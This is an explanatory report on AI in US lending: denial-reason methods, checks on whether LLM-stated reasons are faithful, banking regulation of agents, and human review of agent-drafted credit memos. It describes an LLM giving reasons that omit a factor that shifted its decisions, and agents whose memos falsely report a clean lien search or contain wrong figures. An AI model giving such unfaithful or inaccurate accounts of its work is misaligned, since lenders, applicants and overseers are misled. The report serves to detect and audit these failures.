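The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes separate duties when a credit report contributed to the denial. The lender must disclose the credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The lender must also identify the credit reporting agency and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report, according to the Federal Reserve. The key factors explain the credit score, not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy Regulation B.

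Two CFPB circulars that many discussions of AI in lending cite are no longer in force. The 2022 circular confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, and the 2023 one, which Compliance Alliance quotes, rejected reasons that are "overly broad" or vague. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

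Lenders must still give reasons for a denial, because the statute and the regulation require it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the 2026 amendments to Regulation B also left the notice requirements in place.

### Deriving reasons from a scoring model

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons behind a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. In this invented scorecard, more points are better and 160 is a pass:

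| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 48 | 28 | 50 | 30 |
| Card utilisation | 25 | 43 | 18 | 50 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 31 | 6 | 60 | 35 |
| Late payments | 50 | 40 | −10 | 45 | −5 |
| Total | 120 | 162 | 42 | 205 | 85 |

Card utilisation is the share of a borrower's card limits in use. If the notice gives two reasons, the first method selects the debt-to-income ratio and card utilisation, while the second selects credit history and the debt-to-income ratio. The results differ for the same applicant and scorecard because people who barely pass also tend to have short histories, so a short history stands out only against the wider group.

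Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the pass mark, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. That baseline also shows applicants what they would need to improve.

Subtraction is enough when each factor contributes its own points, but in many models the effect of one factor depends on another. For these, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method developed at Wells Fargo. The lender picks an approved reference profile and switches its factors, one at a time, to the applicant's values. It records how much each switch changes the model's output and averages the results over every possible order. With two factors, the contribution of the first is

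*E*₁ = ½[*f*(*d*₁, *d*₂) − *f*(*a*₁, *d*₂)] + ½[*f*(*d*₁, *a*₂) − *f*(*a*₁, *a*₂)]

Here *f* is the model's output, *d* marks the denied applicant's values, and *a* marks the approved profile's values. The output is usually the log-odds of default, so each extra unit multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7.

The contributions always add up to the full difference between the two profiles, but a notice based on them can still be unhelpful. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 units of risk, though neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 units each to history and utilisation, so a two-reason notice lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit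 bureau had reported that figure wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### How often the baseline changes the reason

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how the baseline affects the reasons given for a denial. They compared each declined applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Removing the fitted model's errors, by replacing it with the true risk formula, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

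They describe one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was extreme. The figures are contributions in log-odds.

| Group of factors | Against random near-passing applicants | Against similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card and other revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| All others | −0.44 | 0.01 |

All the similar applicants had late payments too, so late payments explained less of the difference. The similar applicants used 27% of their credit limits on average, compared with the applicant's 53%, which made revolving credit use the leading reason.

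Comparing the applicant with the random group would make the age of the credit history the second reason for denial, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers deliberately built the simulation so that a young history lowers the risk of applicants with high utilisation. A notice need not explain how a factor counted, so it could list only "length of credit history", which the applicant would probably take to mean "too short".

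Both comparison groups consist of people who narrowly passed, so a lender could defend either under the official interpretation. The interpretation also accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but that phrase is hard to apply when methods give different leading reasons for a third of applicants. A lender should at least choose its baseline before seeing the results and use it consistently, so that it doesn't pick whichever baseline gives the least embarrassing reason.

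### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

When a language model makes the decision, there are no points to subtract. The model can write a reason, but that reason, like the ones an LLM judge gives, may not reflect what caused the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in the reasons it gives. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model suggested details that might matter and wrote pairs of applications to test each one. The researchers reported a detail if it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

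On the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave them a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the one it refused, but found that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the one it approved. A notice based on the refusal would have cited a correct figure, so it would have passed any check against the loan file.

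The 12.4% figure needs careful interpretation. The published effect and significance level imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of these changes may be random variation, and an explanation need not mention religion if religion made no difference. Even in those cases, the ratio can't explain why one version passed and the other failed, because it was the same in both.

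Across the three tasks, the search also found influences that a test limited to race and sex would miss, such as English proficiency and writing formality. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may produce better explanations, but a lender would have to test that on its own agent.

### The factor-change test

A lender can test a stated reason for a denial by changing the cited factor and rerunning the application. If the reason is right, the decision should usually change. The lender then restores that factor and changes one the notice did not cite, which should have less effect. Changing a factor that should never matter, such as religion, should have no effect.

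For the applicant with the 46% debt-to-income ratio, the lender might run each version 20 times, because a language model's decisions vary. These results are invented:

| Version of the application | Denials in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original: 46% ratio, two-year credit history | 19 |
| Ratio lowered to 30% | 18 |
| History lengthened to ten years | 4 |
| Both changed | 1 |

The notice cites the wrong reason. Lowering the ratio made almost no difference, while a longer history reversed most of the denials. If the notice were right, lowering the ratio would have had the larger effect.

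The changes to the application have to be realistic. To lower the debt-to-income ratio, the lender should reduce the debt payments everywhere they appear in the file, or the agent may react to the contradiction instead. Raising the applicant's income would also lower the ratio, but the agent may consider income separately. A sensible rule is to move each factor to a level typical of applicants who narrowly pass, because a large enough sum in savings might get almost any application approved, even if low savings weren't the reason for the denial.

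A genuine reason can also fail the test. If the lender's policy refuses anyone with a ratio above 43% or a history shorter than three years, this applicant breaks both rules and would still be refused after fixing only one. On the scorecard, raising the debt-to-income points to the near-passing average lifts the total only from 120 to 148, still short of 160. Raising the card utilisation points as well takes it to 166, a pass. The lender should therefore change factors in pairs as well as singly, and measure how far the model's score or probability moves if it gives one.

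Twenty runs will reveal only large effects. To find smaller ones, the lender can pool many applications, for example by lowering the debt-to-income ratio in 500 denials that cite it and 500 that don't. If the change reversed 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, the model's citations would help identify which denials depended on the ratio. Equal rates, such as 35% in both groups, would mean the citations don't help.

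Another option is to rank the factors by their measured contribution and compare that ranking with the model's explanation. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) both do this on financial data with SHAP, a widely used method from the same family as the Wells Fargo one. SHAP rankings also depend on a baseline, so a mismatch does not prove that the model's explanation is wrong. The factor-change test is easier to defend because it shows directly what the model does with a different application.

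### Who decides and who writes

A lender can use a language model both to make the loan decision and to explain it. Or it can use a scoring model to make the decision and a language model only to put fixed reason codes (standard labels for reasons for denial) into words.

| | Language model decides and explains | Scoring model decides, language model words the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the reasons | Generated text | Calculated contributions |
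| Repeatable | Not reliably | Yes, with the same model and baseline |
| Left to check | Whether the cited factors drove the decision, and whether uncited ones did | The choice of baseline, the match between factor and code, and the wording |

The second design is much easier to check, and the scoring model may also predict default better. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, the language models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B had AUROCs of only 0.67 and 0.62 when predicting loan repayment, where guessing scores 0.5. Both are small, older models, so these results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

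Matching factors to codes still takes judgment. Sudjianto and Burakov's calculation treats revolving credit as one group, so it can't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them, which are different reasons to an applicant.

A language model can also get the wording wrong. Given the code "debt-to-income ratio", it might write "your income was too low", which is a different reason, or add a remark about savings that no code supports. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that an explanation with no basis in the scoring model's results can be more persuasive than the correct one. A program can check that each sentence matches one code and that the notice contains nothing else. Storing one approved sentence for each code would be simpler.

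The scoring model's codes give the right reasons only if the score decided the application. Under the official interpretation, if an applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from that person's review. If the score falls in a grey band and a reviewer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. Suppose the bakery passes the scoring model, but a credit officer reads the agent's memo and refuses the loan because one customer accounts for 38% of sales. The bank must then take the reason from the officer's review instead of the model's codes, so the officer needs to record it when making the decision.

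## What law and bank supervisors require

Every US lender must give accurate reasons when it denies credit, whatever software it uses. Federal bank supervisors have no comparable rule on checking an agent's credit memo for false statements. In 2026 they issued two sets of nonbinding guidance, one for conventional models and one mainly for generative and agentic AI. But a lender that relies on a flawed memo can still violate the laws on discrimination, denial notices and safe banking, because those laws apply to decisions based on the memo.

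### The model risk guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. The new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, announced the same guidance to national banks and rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

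The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit-scoring model clearly fits this definition. How closely a bank should examine a model depends partly on its inherent risk, which rises with complexity, poor data and the number of critical assumptions. It also depends on its materiality, meaning how much business relies on the model and for what purpose. Even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, for example by applying a score developed for credit cards to loans to bakeries.

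Validation is how a bank checks whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. It has three parts, shown here with examples for a scoring model.

| Part | What the bank examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The design, assumptions and choice of data | Whether records of large firms' defaults suit small ones |
| Outcomes analysis | The model's outputs against real outcomes | Predicted and actual default rates |
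| Ongoing monitoring | Whether changes in products, clients or markets have hurt performance | The same comparison after the bank starts lending to restaurants |

Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents that, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank should also validate a vendor's model, even when the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. Outcomes analysis is especially useful in that case because it needs only the model's outputs and a record of what happened.

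Two other ideas in the guidance also apply well to checking an agent. The first is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who have the knowledge to find problems, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. An LLM critic like the one in Roy and Singh's insurance experiment can supply some of the analysis, but it lacks the standing to get problems fixed. The second is aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on the same data, assumptions or methods, as happens when a bank uses one language model as both agent and judge.

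The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if they have significant exposure to model risk. They state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

### The gap for generative and agentic AI

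A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles still apply to other kinds of AI, so the boundary runs through the middle of a bank's checking system. For the bakery's loan, the definitions seem to give this result:

| Component | Within the guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Yes | It makes a statistical estimate |
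| Program that recalculates debt service coverage | No | It does simple arithmetic |
| Rule that blocks "no tax liens" unless the search succeeded | No | It is a fixed rule |
| Entailment model that returns a probability | Probably | It is AI, but neither generative nor agentic |
| LLM judge | No | It is generative |
| Agent that drafts the memo | No | It is agentic |

A bank could therefore validate a small entailment model under the guidance, which does not cover the agent whose errors that model is supposed to catch. Some verifiers are hard to classify under the guidance. MiniCheck-7B, for example, is a language model, but the bank uses only the probability it assigns to one word.

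The agencies say that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide its controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover, including AI agents. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the OCC was right to drop a framework that didn't fit language models, but that it was risky not to replace it. The article predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and who provides effective challenge.

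The article also warns against assuming that a document is optional because it is called "guidance". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The warning is reasonable, but the 2026 text expressly rules out criticism for non-compliance, so a bank can now object more strongly if an examiner treats the guidance as mandatory. It cannot use that defense if its agent's errors have led to unsafe lending.

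In April the agencies said they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. There is no clear sign that they have done so. The request would only collect comments, so it would not create duties by itself.

In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

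### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The name is misleading because it covers even an ordinary agent that drafts credit memos. The OCC discloses that it used such AI to help prepare the framework and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the result.

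The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and its first example of a bank use is credit decisions. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a false coverage ratio in a memo is a credit risk and a biased denial is a compliance risk, just as if an employee had made the mistake.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the framework's sixteen components. Most describe what a bank "may" or "could" do.

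#### Purpose and risk tiers

Before deploying an agent, and after any material change, a bank may document what the agent is and is not designed to do. The document may also cover who can start the agent, which data and systems it can use, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bakery's agent might have permission to read the loan file, search the lien register and draft a memo, but not to approve the loan or write to the owner.

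A written purpose also makes the trace more useful, because a program can compare each tool call with the list of permitted actions and flag any not on it. If the agent opened another customer's account while preparing the bakery memo, that would be a violation even if every sentence in the memo were true.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The factors include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers, the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and how well the bank can explain the result. The same agent can therefore belong in different tiers for different jobs. An officer can correct a mistake in an internal summary of the credit policy the next day, but if the agent mistakenly sends a denial notice to someone buying a house, the seller may have found another buyer before the lender discovers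 the error.

#### Human review

The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. The choice between them may depend on the potential consequences, the agent's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the action can be reversed.

Approval before use suits credit memos, since an officer has to read them anyway. Monitoring may be enough for an agent that answers questions about branch hours. The OCC describes monitoring as including both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who has the authority and a stop button, but must watch thousands of conversations at once, has little practical ability to intervene.

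#### Testing and monitoring

The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. Neither this principle nor the April guidance sets numerical limits, such as a maximum hallucination rate or a minimum recall for a lender's detectors, so the lender has to set its own and be able to defend them.

Some principles of model risk management may help a bank check an agent's outputs, but the bank may need to adapt them to systems that can give different answers to the same input or that a vendor continually updates. A single validation before launch suits such a system poorly, because an update could change its behaviour. A lender could keep a fixed set of loan files with known errors and run the agent on each file several times after every update.

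Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Rare events are difficult to monitor by random sampling. If an agent writes 10,000 memos a year and 10 of them wrongly report a clean lien search, a reviewer who checks 200 memos at random has only about an 18% chance of finding any of those 10. A program that compares every memo with the search log could find all of them, provided the log records failed searches correctly.

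#### Documentation

The OCC groups testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit under "assurance", which means evidence that the controls still work. For a credit agent, this evidence would include test results and traces. A policy that requires officers to check every memo is weak evidence unless they record what they find.

Data governance may extend to material the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs, while privacy controls may limit what data the bank collects and how long the bank keeps it. These aims can conflict. A full trace of the bakery's loan contains the owner's tax return and bank transactions, so keeping it helps an auditor but gives a thief more private data to steal. The bank could store the documents only in the loan file and put page references and hashes in the trace.

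#### Legal force

Morrison Foerster says the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, but it indicates what examiners may consider. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance anyway. The underlying laws remain binding. Under the framework's compliance component, AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though it may make an outcome harder to explain or a violation harder to detect.

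### What examiners ask

Examiners were asking about AI before the framework came out. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing a June Reuters report, says the subject had begun to come up in routine bank examinations. By October, three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Among other things, they asked whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, use agents in cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems.

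These questions concern security and control more than the accuracy of a credit memo, but they also affect which checking tools a bank chooses. Several of the detectors tested on financial text use Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even a bank that runs a Qwen-based verifier on its own computers would have to answer yes to the first question. Its inventory of AI systems should therefore list the model behind every checker, as well as every agent.

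The OCC's framework is for the banks it supervises, but state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the state supervisors' umbrella group published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A state-chartered bank below the $30 billion mark may therefore learn more about AI from its state examiner than from the federal model risk guidance.

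### Disparate impact after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers banks and other lenders, including those that bank guidance doesn't reach. It forbids discrimination against applicants based on race, sex and several other traits. Regulation B also covered disparate impact until July 21, 2026, when the CFPB's removal of that coverage took effect.

The CFPB reads the act as banning creditors from treating applicants differently because of a protected trait. The act's text does not mention effects, so on this reading disparate impact alone doesn't violate it. Critics reply that Congress intended the act to cover effects as well. The old Regulation B supports them, since it cited the act's legislative history as evidence that Congress wanted an "effects test" borrowed from employment law.

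Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. The rule is therefore a better guide to what the CFPB will enforce than to how a judge would decide an applicant's lawsuit.

The change does not weaken the case for the paired application test, because that test checks for different treatment, which is still unlawful. The change does remove some of the legal basis for comparing the outcomes of real applicants.

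Mortgage lenders have a clear reason to continue with it, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The act applies to loans for buying or improving a home and to loans secured by a home. An ordinary business loan to the bakery would fall outside the act, but a loan secured by the owner's house could fall within it. Some states' laws also cover disparate impact.

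A lender that makes only unsecured loans, in states without such laws, has a weaker legal reason to compare outcomes, and it may worry that an applicant's lawyer could use the results against it. But without the comparison, it would struggle to detect that its agent treats some groups differently, because a paired test covers only the signals somebody thought to change. A large gap that credit scores, incomes and debts don't explain is a reason to look for another signal, such as a neighbourhood or a type of employer. The comparison can also reveal pricing mistakes, as it did for the online platform that Coots and colleagues studied. It seems sensible for most lenders to keep comparing outcomes.

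### Duties and checks

| Duty or recommended practice | Source | Binding? | Check it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat applicants differently because of a protected trait | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Yes | Paired application test on decisions, reasons and memos |
| Give the specific, principal reasons for a denial | Regulation B | Yes | Factor-change test, and a comparison of the notice with the reason codes |
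| Avoid unjustified disparate impact in home lending | Fair Housing Act | Yes | Comparison of real applicants' outcomes |
| Avoid unsafe or unsound practices | Federal banking law | Yes, for banks | Claim checks on memos, with measured error rates |
| Validate and monitor scoring models and other non-generative AI | SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | No | Review of the design, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring |
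| Match controls on agents to the consequences of failure | OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | No | Comparison of the trace with permitted actions, human review, repeated tests and a search for rare, serious errors |

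## How lenders combine automatic checks with human review

US supervisors let each bank decide which checks an agent's credit memo must pass and how many errors are acceptable. A few large banks have described parts of their process, but they say much more about speed than about accuracy.

### What banks report

Three banks have moved beyond pilots in using AI to draft credit documents. The table draws on a TD announcement (2026), on BMO's *Aura* (2026), and on finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*.

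| Bank | What the AI drafts | Stage | What staff do | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD, Canada | Summaries of applications for mortgages and home equity credit lines | In use since January 2026 | A credit adjudicator decides | From an average of 15 hours to under 3 minutes |
| BMO, Canada | Commentary for commercial credit assessments | In use in selected underwriting workflows | Underwriters review the draft and decide | Target of about 50% of underwriting time by fiscal 2028 |
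| DBS, Singapore | Corporate credit memos | Rollout to about 1,500 staff, after a pilot with 150 | Relationship managers and credit risk managers refine the draft | Target of at least 30% of the time spent on memos |

None of these accounts gives an error rate, or says how often staff have to correct a draft.

TD gives the most detail about its checks. Its agents sort the applicant's documents, extract the key facts, calculate income, compare figures with some of the bank's policy requirements, check for consent and look for discrepancies, then write the summary. According to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026), the developers tell the model to use a calculator or spreadsheet for arithmetic, such as converting a pay stub into annual income, and give it definitions of TD's own terms. Both measures should prevent some wrong figures. But the agents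 are checking their own work, and TD doesn't say whether a separate program repeats the checks.

TD says early results are more accurate but does not say by how much. To judge the claim, an outsider would need error rates for the AI's summaries and for the ones staff used to write, measured the same way on similar applications.

The three minutes also cover only producing the summary, not checking it. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, describes the risk that an agent might prepare loan documents in three minutes and a person might then need 11 hours to verify them. Hall sees commercial pressure to report the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours.

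Credit memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, so DBS's target of a 30% cut would free only about 12%, or about five hours of a 40-hour week. On its website, DBS describes a heavier original burden, saying that managers used to spend most of their time on the memo.

Other lenders are at an earlier stage or have said less. Customers Bank, in Pennsylvania, piloted a process meant to close commercial loans in seven days instead of its usual 30 to 60, and its parent company says it is expanding the process (PYMNTS, *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days*, 2026). BNY and Capital One keep people in the loop "at every turn" of their agentic tools, according to Evident's *Why agentic is so hard*. In *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026), accounting advisers say that banks use AI for routine work on loan files but do not let it decide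 how much to set aside for bad loans.

Adoption has still moved quickly. The credit portfolio managers' association IACPM and McKinsey (2025) surveyed lenders on generative AI in March 2025. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports that no bank had yet fully deployed the technology to pull together information for credit decisions, and that 27% of institutions were piloting it. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking banks' claims "with a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return.

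### The bakery memo from draft to signature

TD, BMO and DBS do not publish a complete sequence of checks. A workable sequence for the bakery's memo would be five automatic checks, then review by two people.

| Stage | What happens to the bakery memo | What stops a memo here |
|---|---|---|
| Source check | The program finds pages for revenue and the policy minimum, but none for the lien claim | A figure or citation with no matching page |
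| Recalculation | Coverage comes out at 1.30, not 1.45 | A difference beyond the tolerance, or no agreed formula |
| Text verdict | A verifier finds the sentence about the 38% customer | A contradicted or unverifiable claim |
| Trace check | The log shows that the lien search timed out | A failed step that the memo doesn't mention |
| Bias screen | The agent reports the same strengths and risks under another owner's name | A strength or risk that appears under only one name |
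| Analyst | The analyst reruns the lien search and corrects the two false claims | An open flag, or an important risk that the memo omits |
| Approver | The approver weighs $12,000 of spare cash a year against dependence on one customer | An unresolved question, or a weak case for the loan |

The source check comes before the recalculation because recalculating from the wrong inputs can't show that a figure is correct. A failed check should keep the memo from the approver, but the remaining automatic checks should still run so that the analyst gets one list of problems instead of getting the memo back four times. The list should group the missing lien source with the timeout, which explains why the source is missing.

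The bias screen has to be handled differently, because one pair of drafts can't show that the agent is biased. If the agent mentions the 38% customer under only one owner's name, the analyst can add the missing risk. If similar differences recur across many files, the bank should suspend the agent, because correcting individual memos wouldn't fix the cause. Drafting every memo several times is expensive, so a lender might run the screen on a sample of files.

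After the analyst makes corrections, the lender should repeat the source check, recalculation and text verdict on every changed sentence. Guo and colleagues found that automatic rewriting introduced a new error into about 4% of repaired claims, and people mistype figures too.

The approver should also see what the analyst corrected, because errors tend to come in groups, though how strongly depends on the agent. In the investment memos that Luo and colleagues checked, Codex memos with at least one contradicted claim had 3.0 on average, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for the other three agents. Codex wrote 25 memos with six or more contradicted claims, while no other agent wrote more than one such memo. Someone who confirms one error in a memo from an agent like Codex should therefore expect to find two more. The bakery's draft had three bad claims out of five, but an approver who saw only the corrected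 version would have no reason to ask for a full rereading.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that an agent's memos contain 1,000 claims, of which 40 are false, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 6% false alarm rate. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

| | False claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 58 | 94 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 902 | 906 |

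Although the detector is good, only 38% of its flags mark real errors. A memo with 60 claims would have five or six flags on average, and about two of them would be real. Checking those flags takes far less time than checking all 60 claims, but the reviewer has to stay patient when most of them are false alarms.

The four missed errors amount to 0.4% of claims. If errors are independent, the chance that a 60-claim memo contains at least one is

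1 − 0.996⁶⁰ ≈ 21%

Without the detector it would be 91%. If errors cluster, fewer memos would be affected, but each of those would have more errors.

The 21% figure depends on the reviewer recognising every real error the detector flags, but a reviewer who has just dismissed several false alarms may dismiss a real error too.

| Detector's recall | Flagged errors that the reviewer confirms | Errors left per 1,000 claims | Chance of at least one in a 60-claim memo |
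|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 4.0 | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 7.6 | 37% |
| 95% | 80% | 9.6 | 44% |
| 90% | 80% | 11.2 | 49% |

When reviewers dismiss one in five real errors, the share of flawed memos more than doubles. A lender would then gain more by getting reviewers to confirm 90% of flagged errors than by raising the detector's recall to 95%.

Many current detectors would do worse than this one. The decision models in the GauntletScore panel catch about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 11% of supported ones. On the same 1,000 claims, such a model would miss 13 errors and raise about 106 false alarms, and only one flag in five would mark an actual error. Recalculation and trace checks would catch some of the 13 missed errors, which is a good reason not to rely on a text verifier alone.

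### How often people miss AI mistakes

People who check a system that is nearly always right tend to stop looking closely, a habit called automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to prefer a machine's answer to one's own judgment or to contrary evidence. When the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety framework, the most common answer was automation bias, chosen by 34%, according to American Banker.

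In the experiment closest to credit work, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a generic AI that discriminated as a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which describes the experiment, adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove the influence of people's own prejudices.

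A lender that relies on a credit officer to catch a biased agent has a serious problem, because an officer sees one application at a time and bias shows up only in comparisons. The lender has to find the bias with paired tests before the agent's advice reaches the officer. It should also compare how often officers overrule the agent for applicants from different groups, since officers can add a bias of their own.

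The most striking results come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of those cases correctly, compared with 79.7% of the cases where the suggestion was right. Very experienced readers resisted better, but they too got fewer than half of the misleading cases right (45.5%, against 82.3%).

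*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with advice, the expert changed their answer on whether the share exceeded 25%. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all the assessments. Since the 560 include cases where the advice was right, the experts must have given in to wrong advice in more than 7% of the cases where they received it.

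The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a credit office, a reviewer may be able to accept a sentence with one click but have to open a tax return to correct it.

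*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts working in their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. So a credit officer who faces consequences for a bad loan may be more careful than these experiments suggest.

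On the other hand, the radiologists were experts too, and nearly a third of the suggestions they were given were wrong. A credit officer may read dozens of good memos between bad ones. Hall thinks people find rare errors the hardest to catch, which would make the officer's task harder than the radiologists'. No experiment described here measured how many false claims a credit officer catches in an AI-written memo, so a lender has to measure that itself.

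### Keeping reviewers alert

#### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to put known ones into some of their memos. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, suggests tracking how many they catch and sharing the results anonymously with the team.

Lenders can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose a lender plants 40 errors in a month's memos, and reviewers catch 32 of them (80%) along with 24 real errors. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 real errors, and reviewers missed six. The lender must keep a register of the planted errors and block each memo until someone has removed them.

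An ordinary program can write test memos without a language model. *The More the Better?* (2026), which studies automatic reviewers, uses 300 credit assessment memos generated this way from public credit card records. Each has about 1,100 words in eight sections. The reviewers check each memo against six written requirements, and the correct answer is known for all 1,800 combinations of memo and requirement. The median memo has two defects, but 21 memos have none, so a reviewer can't assume that every memo has a defect.

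The planted errors should resemble the ones that agents really make. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos in the study by Luo and colleagues found four recurring patterns:

| Pattern | Example for a credit memo |
|---|---|
| Time | An event from after the period that the accounts cover |
| Unit | A fall in revenue that the memo reports as a rise |
| Context | A figure from the row above the right one |
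| Concept | Operating cash flow in place of free cash flow, which also deducts investment spending |

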